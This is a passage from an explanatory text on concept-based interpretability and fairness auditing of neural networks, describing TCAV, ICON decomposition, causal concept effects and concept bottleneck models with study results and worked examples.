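Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were classes the networks had learned to predict. Some results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

Other results pointed to bias in the training data. Stock and Cisse had already noticed that one network associated ping-pong balls with people of a particular race. Kim and colleagues measured this association with TCAV, and the signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. This was consistent with earlier computer-generated images of what the network associated with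 dumbbells, which showed an arm holding the weight. The dumbbell test needed only 30 pictures per concept, all from an image search engine.

They also sorted other pictures by how closely their activations aligned with each CAV, to check whether the CAVs matched their names. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" CAV, the top three all showed women. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes. Executives often wear pinstripes, so the second result fits the CAV's name, but it also suggests that the vector had picked up clothing as well as occupation.

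The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors use for that level and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

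That is a useful lead, but it does not fully explain the error. The TCAV score measured how the aneurysms affected the network's score for level 1. Explaining why the network chose level 2 too often would also require testing how the aneurysms affected the score for level 2.

### The planted-caption experiment

Nobody knew for certain what GoogLeNet relied on, so Kim and colleagues also built a test case where they knew the answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each one. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab", while with 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word instead.

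Testing each network on pictures without captions showed what it had learned to use, since only a network that relied on the image would still do well. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the image, even the one that could have used the caption alone because it was always correct. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became noisier.

Kim and colleagues made one set of CAVs from the pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores closely followed the results of the caption-free test.

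They then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to answer the same question using saliency maps. Each person saw maps for one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, and completed six tasks that covered the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10.

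People using the maps identified the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against relying on those two kinds of map for this purpose, but weaker evidence that TCAV helps people, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. The captions were also easy to isolate as a concept, which is seldom true of a person's sex or race.

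### Testing a toxic-language classifier

The method also works on text. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested a public classifier that rates online comments for toxicity and for specific problems such as insults and threats. Its developers had trained it on more than 1.8 million comments with a method meant to reduce bias against identity groups. The researchers wanted to know whether the classifier used sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a sentence, in the same way for every group.

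They defined each concept with short sentences instead of collecting examples. For "very negative", they put each of 100 adjectives into the sentence "They are ___", and they did the same for four other levels of sentiment. This avoids much of the unrelated content in real examples. They made 100 CAVs per concept, each by averaging the activations for 50 of these sentences, and measured the derivatives on 1,000 random tweets.

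Nejadgholi and colleagues computed their CAVs as averages, not as the perpendicular to a boundary, so 0.5 was no longer a suitable neutral value. They instead compared each concept with a control concept of random tweets, which scored 0 for every label.

For toxicity, "very negative" scored 0.87 and "negative" 0.47, while neutral and positive sentiment scored 0. This is roughly what one would want. The results changed when they replaced "They" with the name of a group:

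| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Neutral | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

Even sentences describing Black or gay people with words like "wonderful" pushed the classifier towards "toxic". It responded too little to hostile sentences about disabled people. Such a classifier might flag friendly comments about the first two groups and miss abuse of the third. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend adding positive comments about Black and gay people, and very negative comments about disabled people, to the training data.

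They also checked the scores against actual predictions. Adding a very negative sentence to a random tweet raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, a negative one by 0.12, and a neutral one by 0.01. When they mixed very negative and very positive sentences into a single concept, the average rise was 0.11, but the TCAV score was only 0.01. They take this as a strength of TCAV, because the mixture is not a coherent concept. But it also shows that a concept can score near zero and have an effect almost as large as the one behind the score of 0.47.

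The study used only one sentence pattern. It tested comments about these groups, so it cannot show how the classifier treats comments written by their members.

### Recent audits with concept vectors

More recent audits often keep the concept vector but measure something other than the TCAV score. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) examined open-weight language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in four simulated decision tasks. In one, the models rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The researchers found a direction for gender in each model's activations, shifted the activations along it by different amounts, and fitted a line to the resulting probability of a "bad" rating. The slope measures the size of the effect, which a TCAV score does not.

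For Llama 3.1, changing the applicant's stated gender made a difference of only 0.7 percentage points, but shifting the activations gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with worse ratings for men. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues left gender out of the profiles and added first names. Names that US records list for only one sex produced a 4.3-point gap in the same direction. A test that changed only the word "male" or "female" would have missed most of this bias.

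The results on race are harder to interpret because they depend on the test used. Cyberey and colleagues derived a race direction from text in African American and mainstream white American dialects, and asked the models whether to convict defendants on the basis of their speech. For Saul-7B, a legal model, moving towards "black" raised convictions with a sensitivity of 19.7 points. A second race direction, from a different dataset, also raised convictions, but with a sensitivity of 4.6 points. By contrast, when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model's conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for black defendants than for white ones.

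Other audits distinguish between what a model encodes and what affects its output. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) studied two systems that grade spoken English. In the audio-based system, a linear probe identified the speaker's gender with 85% balanced accuracy, yet the predicted grade barely changed along the gender CAV. In the transcript-only system, the predicted grade rose along the CAV for "Dutch". Human examiners had also graded Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher than others on a six-point scale, so this sensitivity may partly reflect real differences in proficiency.

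*Beyond Genre* (2025), an audit of music models, uses "TCAV score" for the share of samples whose activations lie on the concept's side of the boundary. Unlike TCAV scores that measure an effect on the output, this share measures what a model encodes, because its calculation involves no derivative of any prediction.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) altered parts of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The unaltered model labelled 78% of female doctors in their test as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. They used concept vectors made from words such as "woman" and "man" to pick out four small components of the network, then replaced each component's output with its average output. A measure of the association between gender and predicted occupation, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from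 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. The components therefore carried some of the bias, but most of it remained.

### What a high score for "female" means

Suppose that "female" has a TCAV score of 0.9 for the class "apron" and passes the significance test. This means that, at the chosen layer, a small step along the direction separating these pictures of women from the comparison pictures raises the apron score for about 90% of apron pictures, which is a good reason to investigate further.

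A TCAV score doesn't show how biased a model is. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five networks to distinguish doctors from nurses, each on data with a different share of men among the doctors and the same share of women among the nurses. They compared the TCAV scores for "doctor" with the gap in accuracy between groups.

| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap (points) | Score for "man" | Score for "woman" |
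|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 100% | 54% |
| 75% | 3.7 | 96% | 57% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 89% | 82% |
| 25% | 9.2 | 58% | 91% |
| 0% | 25.9 | 62% | 94% |

The scores point in the right direction but are a poor measure of the gap's size. When the share of men fell from 25% to zero, the gap almost tripled, but the score for "woman" rose by only three points. The score for "woman" was still 82% in the balanced network, which an auditor with no other networks for comparison might have mistaken for a strong bias.

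A high score also doesn't prove that the direction stands for sex alone. Tong and Kagal describe a gender concept as a "bag of concepts", because pictures of men may also share white shirts or office backgrounds. Most of the people in their example pictures were white, so their gender CAVs partly measured race. Correlated concepts can cause false positives in several ways. In the apron test, for example, pictures of women taken in kitchens could produce a high score even if the network ignored sex.

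The concept score also does not show that any decision would change. If an image's score for the apron class is far above its scores for all other classes, a small rise or fall does not change the label. An auditor would still have to compare the model's error rates on men and women wearing aprons.

A low score does not show that a model is fair. Nejadgholi and colleagues stress that a model can respond to every tested concept as expected and still be unfair.

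## Whether a concept is used or merely correlated

To find out whether a network responds to a concept or to something that merely occurs with it, an auditor has to separate three claims:

- The network encodes the concept, so a linear probe can read it from the activations.
- The concept correlates with the output, so scores are higher or lower on average for inputs that have it.
- The network uses the concept, so changing the concept while everything else stays the same changes the score.

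A network can encode a concept without using it. Rane and colleagues cite two studies of this. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes recovered concepts accurately even when the concepts were irrelevant to a model's task. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from models' activations and found that predictions often stayed the same.

TCAV is meant to detect whether a model uses a concept. If the model doesn't use it, the class score should hardly change as activations move in the concept's direction. This test works only if the concept activation vector (CAV) points in that direction.

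### A concept the model ignores

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, that are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.75. The model's score is 2a₁, so a₂ has no effect on it. The concept is "a₂ above zero".

The layer encodes this concept perfectly, since a₂ shows whether it is present. The concept also correlates with the output. Among examples with the concept, a₂ averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a₁ averages 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. About 77% of these examples have a positive score, compared with 23% of the others. Yet the model doesn't use the concept, because the score is 2a₁ and changing a₂ alone doesn't affect it.

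One common way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. Here the difference is (1.2, 1.6), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The gradient of the score is (2, 0) everywhere, so the directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every input. Because this is always positive, the TCAV score is 1.0 even though the model ignores the concept. More examples would not correct the score, because they would only bring the CAV closer to (0.6, 0.8).

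A classifier that recovers the true boundary, a₂ = 0, gives the CAV (0, 1) and, correctly, a derivative of zero. But the TCAV score is then 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the class score on every input. A tiny estimation error might change the CAV to (0.01, 1.00), which makes every derivative 0.02 and the TCAV score 1.0.

Classifiers are not always the better choice. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier's CAV can diverge from the concept's true direction because it also picks up distractors, which are signals unrelated to the concept that help to separate the examples. Suppose a₁ is now the concept (+1 or −1) plus some noise, and a₂ is the same noise alone. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ recovers the concept exactly, so the classifier's CAV is (0.71, −0.71). If the model's score is 2a₂, which is unrelated to the concept, every derivative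 along this CAV is −1.4. The difference of averages gives the CAV (1, 0) and the correct derivative of zero. Pahde and colleagues recommend pattern-based CAVs, which model the concept signal instead of the best separation. The difference of averages is a simple version of these.

Each way of computing the CAV therefore fails in one of the examples. In the first example, a₁ and a₂ might be correlated only because two unrelated properties happened to occur together in the pictures. But adding the concept to a picture might instead raise both activations and therefore the score, in which case the CAV (0.6, 0.8) gives the right answer. The activations could look identical in both cases, so an auditor may not be able to tell from them which one applies.

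### Entangled concepts

Trained networks have the same problem. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes to control which properties occurred together. One class was "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" also scored highly, because its CAV had become more similar to the one for "triangle".

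Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled. They think the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles in the test set. This is good evidence that the network didn't need red, since triangles could still have other colours. But red could still have had a small effect on the score without changing any decision, and TCAV counts even tiny increases.

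A CAV can also represent the absence of other concepts. For example, when each shape had a single colour, the CAV for "red" pointed away from "blue" and "green".

Entanglement is a particular problem for fairness audits because many visible properties correlate with sex or race. Rane and colleagues describe work on celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appeared almost only on men. The CAVs for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and shifting an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair. If a hiring model had a high score for "necktie", an auditor could not tell from that score whether the model responded to clothing or to sex. Models built around named concepts have a related problem when a concept's value carries information that its name does not describe.

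### Layers that disagree

The result can also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one to an earlier layer has the same effect, for every input, as adding the other to a later layer. They prove this is possible only if the calculation between the layers consists of a linear part and a part that repeats with each step along the first CAV.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition because many replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then adds 1 to the result, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single step in the later layer can match both effects.

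In the shapes data, according to TCAV, "cross" raised the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next. Probes identified the shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, so the network had not lost the information.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are with a score that runs from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that six agree and two do not. The average was 0.841 for the shapes and 0.868 for a network trained on photographs, but 23% of the scores for the shapes and 14% for the photographs were 0.5 or lower. An auditor who tests only one layer will therefore sometimes get the opposite result from testing another.

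Nicolson and colleagues found both problems in a melanoma classifier. According to TCAV, a ruler in the picture raised the melanoma score at one layer and lowered it at another, although the probes' accuracy at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The CAVs for regular and irregular blood-vessel patterns should have pointed in different directions, but they were more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this was because both used the same comparison pictures, and they concluded that the scores for the medical concepts could not be interpreted.

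Researchers recommend testing several layers and checking whether the concept activation vectors (CAVs) of related concepts have the expected similarities. These checks can reveal a bad CAV, but an auditor still needs other evidence to determine which concepts the model uses.

### Concepts with almost no effect

Another difficulty is that TCAV scores are unstable when a concept hardly affects the output, as Wenkmann and Garreau described. Their tests included the concept "female" in a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

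The α-TCAV analysis by Schnoor and colleagues, published in May 2026, explains why more examples may not help. If a concept has no effect on a picture's score, using 100 times as many examples typically brings the estimated derivative ten times closer to zero, but the estimate is still positive about half the time. All the pictures share one concept activation vector (CAV), so their errors may not cancel out.

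For a fixed number of examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs of modest size, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance of the TCAV score by s. Schnoor and colleagues prefer instead to compute one CAV from all the examples and use their smooth score. To set the score's steepness for each picture, they divide the derivative by its standard error and multiply by a constant κ before applying the cumulative normal distribution Φ.

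They propose two values for κ. With κ = 1, the result is the probability that the true derivative is positive, if positive and negative values were equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the result has the same mean as an average of s runs and no larger variance. For a picture whose true derivative is zero, the options compare as follows under their model, which assumes normally distributed errors:

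| Method | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| One run, positive or not | 0.50 |
| Average of five runs | 0.22 |
| Smooth score, κ = 0.5 (matches five runs) | 0.18 |
| Smooth score, κ = 1 | 0.29 |

The last figure is fairly high because the score is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single result could still badly mislead someone who reads the score as a measure of importance.

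Splitting the examples into smaller sets and training a concept activation vector (CAV) on each pulls the score towards 0.5. Suppose the true derivative is one tenth of the noise from a single example, and there are 400 examples. A CAV trained on all 400 gives a positive derivative with probability Φ(0.1 × √400) = Φ(2), or about 98%. For a CAV trained on 80, the probability is Φ(0.89), or about 81%. Averaging five runs of 80 makes the score steadier, but its expected value is still about 81%, which understates the evidence from the full 400 examples.

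Smoothing deals only with random error, and Schnoor and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove confounding from the concept's direction. They tested their method on photographs of birds, where some attributes are more common in certain species. Balancing the species when computing the CAV sometimes changed the results considerably, but smoothing barely changed the ranking of concepts. In the first worked example, a smooth score based on the CAV (0.6, 0.8) would approach 1 as the amount of data grew.

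### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues argue that many of these errors come from testing one concept at a time. In August 2026 they published ICON decomposition, which analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome, the label the model is supposed to predict. It estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations is explained by each concept and by the outcome.

Suppose a melanoma model's final score has a correlation of 0.8 with the diagnosis and 0.4 with the presence of a ruler, and the diagnosis and ruler have a correlation of 0.5. On its own, the ruler explains 0.4² = 16% of the variance in the score. But if the ruler were related to the score only through the diagnosis, we would expect the same correlation, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. ICON credits the stronger variable first, so it attributes 0.8² = 64% of the variance to the diagnosis and none to the ruler, leaving 36%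 unexplained.

A hidden layer may have thousands of activations, so ICON needs more steps:

1. Rescale every activation, concept and outcome to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Use partial least squares, a standard statistical method, to find one weighted combination of the activations and one of the concepts and outcome that have the largest possible covariance.
3. Subtract what this pair of combinations accounts for and look for another pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
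4. For each pair, rank the concepts and outcome by their squared weights. Credit each with only the variance it explains beyond those ranked above it.
5. Add up the credits over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance. The remainder is the unexplained share.

The order in step 4 is a convention, because the data do not determine which of two correlated variables should receive the variance they share. If the ruler's correlation with the score were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the ruler would receive 12% of the variance with the diagnosis first and 49% with the ruler first. Rane and colleagues favour the stronger variable to reduce false alarms, though this can give too little credit to a real but weaker shortcut.

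### How ICON performed in tests

Rane and colleagues first used simulated images, for which they could calculate each concept's true share of the importance by changing the concept in the process that generated the images. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts, most of which had no influence on the images. They measured error as the fraction of the total importance that a method assigned to the wrong variables. In the layer just before the output, the error was 0.22 for ICON and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

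ICON was also much less sensitive to irrelevant correlations. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's estimate of the irrelevant concept's importance grew at least eightfold, while ICON's grew by at most 20%. The comparison with probes and CAVs somewhat favors ICON, because the true values were shares of variance, which only ICON estimates.

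In the next test, which used photographs of skin conditions, Rane and colleagues inserted a microscope-lens artifact into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. As the artifact became more common, its share of the importance that ICON gave to the named artifacts and diagnoses at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. Its contribution to accuracy rose to 7.0 percentage points. A concept can therefore account for a large share of the variance but have a much smaller effect on accuracy.

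They then examined the network trained without the artifact, using auditing datasets in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on every dataset. The probe assigned it up to 12%, and this share rose with the correlation even though the network had not changed. ICON did find the artifact in the early layers, which still encoded it, but its share disappeared in later layers.

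Brain scans were a harder test because nobody knew what the models relied on. One network distinguished middle-aged and older people who often binge-drink from people who never do with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, and drinking status explained almost nothing beyond that. A probe also pointed to body mass index, past addiction and drinking status itself. When Rane and colleagues trained the network on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with binge drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so sex appears to account for about two thirds of the original gain over guessing.

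The other network estimated people's age from their brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. At the output, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance to age and under 1% to the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe also gave high scores to several other concepts, especially employment status, which is related to age because older people are more often retired.

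Rane and colleagues ran two checks on the eight concepts that were in either method's top five. For six of them, they could assemble a group of people in which the concept did not correlate with age. The network's average error in these groups did not differ significantly from that in matched groups, and the largest difference was 0.07 years. The researchers also tested whether the predictions still depended on each concept after controlling for age and the other concepts. The date of the scan, reaction time and alcohol use passed this test. These were the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, although their shares were tiny. Employment status did not pass, and neither did sex or household income, which only the probe had ranked highly.

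ICON has three main limitations. It assumes that layers encode concepts linearly, so it may underweight a concept encoded in a more complicated way. It also relies on observed correlations, and Rane and colleagues advise confirming its findings with targeted tests. Finally, it cannot discover a concept that is missing from the list. If the listed concepts leave much of a layer's activity unexplained, a concept may be missing or the encoding may be nonlinear. In the skin-cancer networks, the listed concepts left about 80% or more of the activity unexplained in every hidden layer.

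### Changing the concept in the input

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a concept is to change it in the input. Researchers did this when they swapped side markers between chest X-rays. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turn the idea into a general measure:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(I) is the model's output for image I, and E is the average. The "do" means adding or removing the concept C, instead of selecting images that already have or lack it. If bicycles usually appear near cars in street photographs, pictures with cars will tend to have higher bicycle scores. But if editing out the cars leaves those scores unchanged, the CaCE of "car" is zero.

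Goyal and colleagues tested this on generated pictures of a single red or green bar, where the class was the bar's direction. In one dataset, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network learned to ignore colour and made the same prediction when they recoloured a bar, so the CaCE was zero. The TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They also trained networks on other mixtures:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True CaCE | Difference in average output | TCAV score |
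|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference in average output between red and green bars, as they occur in the data, was 0.21 even for the network that ignored colour, because red bars were more often horizontal. TCAV gave high scores to the three networks that used colour, but an auditor could not have relied on it to establish that the fourth did not use it.

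Changing one property of an ordinary photograph is much harder. Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, to produce pictures with or without a chosen concept. Keeping the same numbers and switching the concept produces a pair of pictures that should differ only in that concept. The average difference in the explained model's output over many pairs estimates the causal concept effect (CaCE). Another version starts from a real picture, estimates the numbers that would produce it, and generates a copy with the concept switched.

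The first version came close to the true value in the bar experiments, estimating 0.44 in one case where the CaCE was 0.39. The version based on real pictures estimated only 0.04 in the same case, which would have made a substantial shortcut look harmless. On celebrity photographs, both versions gave plausible estimates of how blonde hair affected a classifier of men and women. But the true effect was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues could compare these estimates only with results from another image generator.

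A generator can also learn the correlations the test is supposed to avoid, for instance by adding cars when someone asks for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Switching the class label should have a large effect on the output, and switching a meaningless random label should have almost none. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, but passing both does not prove the estimate is right.

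CaCE is more practical than TCAV for outside auditors because it needs access only to the model's outputs. However, the auditor needs a way to change the inputs, and Goyal and colleagues trained their generators on the classifier's own training data, which a company might not share. CaCE is an average, so it can hide opposite effects that cancel out.

It is not always clear what it means to change only a person's sex or race in an image. Goyal and colleagues describe an ideal test of whether a classifier for doctors depends on sex, which would replace every male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. A generator might also make the hair longer, and the auditor would have to decide whether hair length is part of the concept. If the classifier's output changed only when hair length did, the classifier would be responding to hair, but it could still recognise female doctors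 less often than male ones.

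## Models built to decide through named concepts

TCAV, ICON and CaCE try to establish which concepts a trained network uses. A developer can instead build the concepts into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern deep networks and named the design.

### From image to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor g, usually a deep network, turns an image x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x). A much smaller model f then computes the answer, y = f(ĉ), without receiving the image.

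Suppose a knee model has two concepts and computes

score = 1.2 × (bone spurs) + 0.9 × (narrowed joint) − 1.0,

where a score above zero means arthritis. For one X-ray, the concept predictor gives 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for a narrowed joint. The score is 1.08 + 0.18 − 1.0 = 0.26, so the model predicts arthritis. A doctor looks at the X-ray, decides that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image, and changes its value to 0. The score becomes 0 + 0.18 − 1.0 = −0.82, and the prediction changes to no arthritis.

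Koh and colleagues call this correction an intervention. It changes a value inside the model but does not show what causes the patient's condition. For example, swelling could help a model predict arthritis without causing the disease.

Training requires images with labels for both the concepts (c) and the answer (y). Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them, where L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer:

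- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to predict the answer from g's outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) over the training images. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network.

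Suppose g tends to output only 0.6 when spurs are present. Sequential training can compensate by giving spurs a larger weight in f, but independent training cannot, because it trains f only on the true values. Joint training can also change the 0.6, and may move it away from what the doctor means by "bone spurs" if that improves the final answer.

On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as a standard network. The task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, and the typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for bottleneck models with sequential or joint training, 0.435 for those with independent training and 0.441 for the standard network. This was a favourable case because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour, the bottleneck models made more errors than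 the standard one.

The design has three claimed benefits:

1. People can see the reasons for an answer.
2. A feature that is not on the list, such as a hospital tag, cannot influence the answer.
3. People can correct the model's errors.

### Seeing the reasons

In the worked example, spurs contributed 1.08 to the score and narrowing contributed 0.18. These figures show exactly how f reached its result, without any need to estimate it afterwards. But they don't explain why g gave spurs a value of 0.9, because g is as opaque as any other deep network. In Koh and colleagues' knee models, f was itself a small three-layer network, so a doctor could learn how it weighed the concepts only by changing their values and seeing how the grade changed.

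Concept values from a bottleneck model are more accurate than those an auditor can later recover from a standard network. Koh and colleagues compared bottleneck models with linear probes trained on a standard network. On bird photos, the probes got 9% of attributes wrong and the bottleneck models 3%. On knee X-rays, the typical concept error was 0.68 with the probes and 0.53 with the bottleneck models.

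### Keeping unlisted features out

A hospital tag in an image could still influence the answer, because g, which predicts the concepts, receives the whole image. The argument that the tag has no influence relies on the fact that f, which predicts the answer, receives only the listed concepts.

In the earlier example of 1,000 knee X-rays, 450 of the 500 tagged images and 50 of the 500 untagged ones show arthritis. If 90% of patients with arthritis have bone spurs, compared with 10% of the others, then 410 of the tagged images show spurs, but only 90 of the untagged ones do. A concept predictor that used only the tag would be right about spurs 82% of the time. The model's explanation would then cite bone spurs even though its diagnosis depended on the tag.

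The tag predicts spurs less well (82%) than arthritis itself (90%), however, so a model that has to learn to recognize spurs gains somewhat less from relying on it. Koh and colleagues tested a much stronger version of this effect with a dataset they called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using a different type of place for each species. All the robins might appear against the sky, for example. In the test images they reassigned the places, so the robins might all be on grassy plains. The table compares the resulting error rates with those of models trained and tested on the original photographs.

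| Model | Error, original photographs | Error, reassigned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared on many backgrounds in training. But they still misidentified about half the birds. They also got around 7% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% on the original photographs, which suggests that the backgrounds influenced the concept predictions too. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

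Later tests looked at the concept predictors directly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of the bird photographs. Hiding the part that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the part for an unrelated concept changed it by almost as much, 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail hidden, because it could infer the colour from the head or body. The training labels may have encouraged this, because Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, so recognising the species was enough to get the tail right.

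Concept predictors can depend on irrelevant parts of an image even when concept labels are not correlated. Raman and colleagues also generated pictures in which the shape in one position revealed nothing about the shapes elsewhere. The models predicted every concept perfectly, but changes designed to fool them could shift a concept's value by at least 0.4 on average, even when made only outside the relevant area. Such changes would rarely occur by chance. In more natural tests, training on a wider variety of concept combinations made the predictors depend less on irrelevant content.

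In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe an earlier study by Margeloiu and colleagues that used saliency maps and reached a similar conclusion. The maps for individual concepts highlighted background as well as the relevant part of the image. Even a concept predictor that uses the right part of the image can pass on information outside the listed concepts through the exact value it gives a concept. This problem is called information leakage.

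A bottleneck also does not exclude a spurious feature that is on its concept list. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a test on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually, but not always, matches the type of bird. When the list included background concepts, the models relied on them. Retraining a standard linear version with only bird concepts raised accuracy in the worst-performing groups by about 13 percentage points. The concept names made the problem easy to find, but someone still had to decide that a watery background is a bad reason to predict a waterbird.

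### Correcting the model

Koh and colleagues simulated a doctor by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, but a large improvement took several. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated bird expert never made a mistake.

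Correcting a model's concepts does not always improve its answers. When Koh and colleagues jointly trained a knee model with λ = 0.01, which gave concept accuracy little weight, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Independent training gave the best results after all ten corrections but slightly worse results without any. Corrections also helped less when f, the step from concepts to answer, was linear, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain. A hospital would have to test how a model responds to corrections, because accuracy on concepts and answers does not guarantee that corrections will help.

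Many newer models add a bypass, a second route from the image to the answer, because a short list of concepts may leave out something the task needs. The claim that unlisted features cannot affect the answer no longer holds for these models. A bypass can also make correcting the concepts less effective, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* when they added noise to bird photographs. After they corrected every concept, a plain bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but a model with a bypass remained much less accurate on the noisy images because the noise still affected the information passing through the bypass. Their own model, MixCEM, reduces the influence of this information when the concept predictions are uncertain.

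An intervention corrects only one prediction. If the concept predictor mistakes a hospital tag for bone spurs, the doctor will have to notice and correct the same mistake for each new patient with a tag.

### Concept lists from a language model

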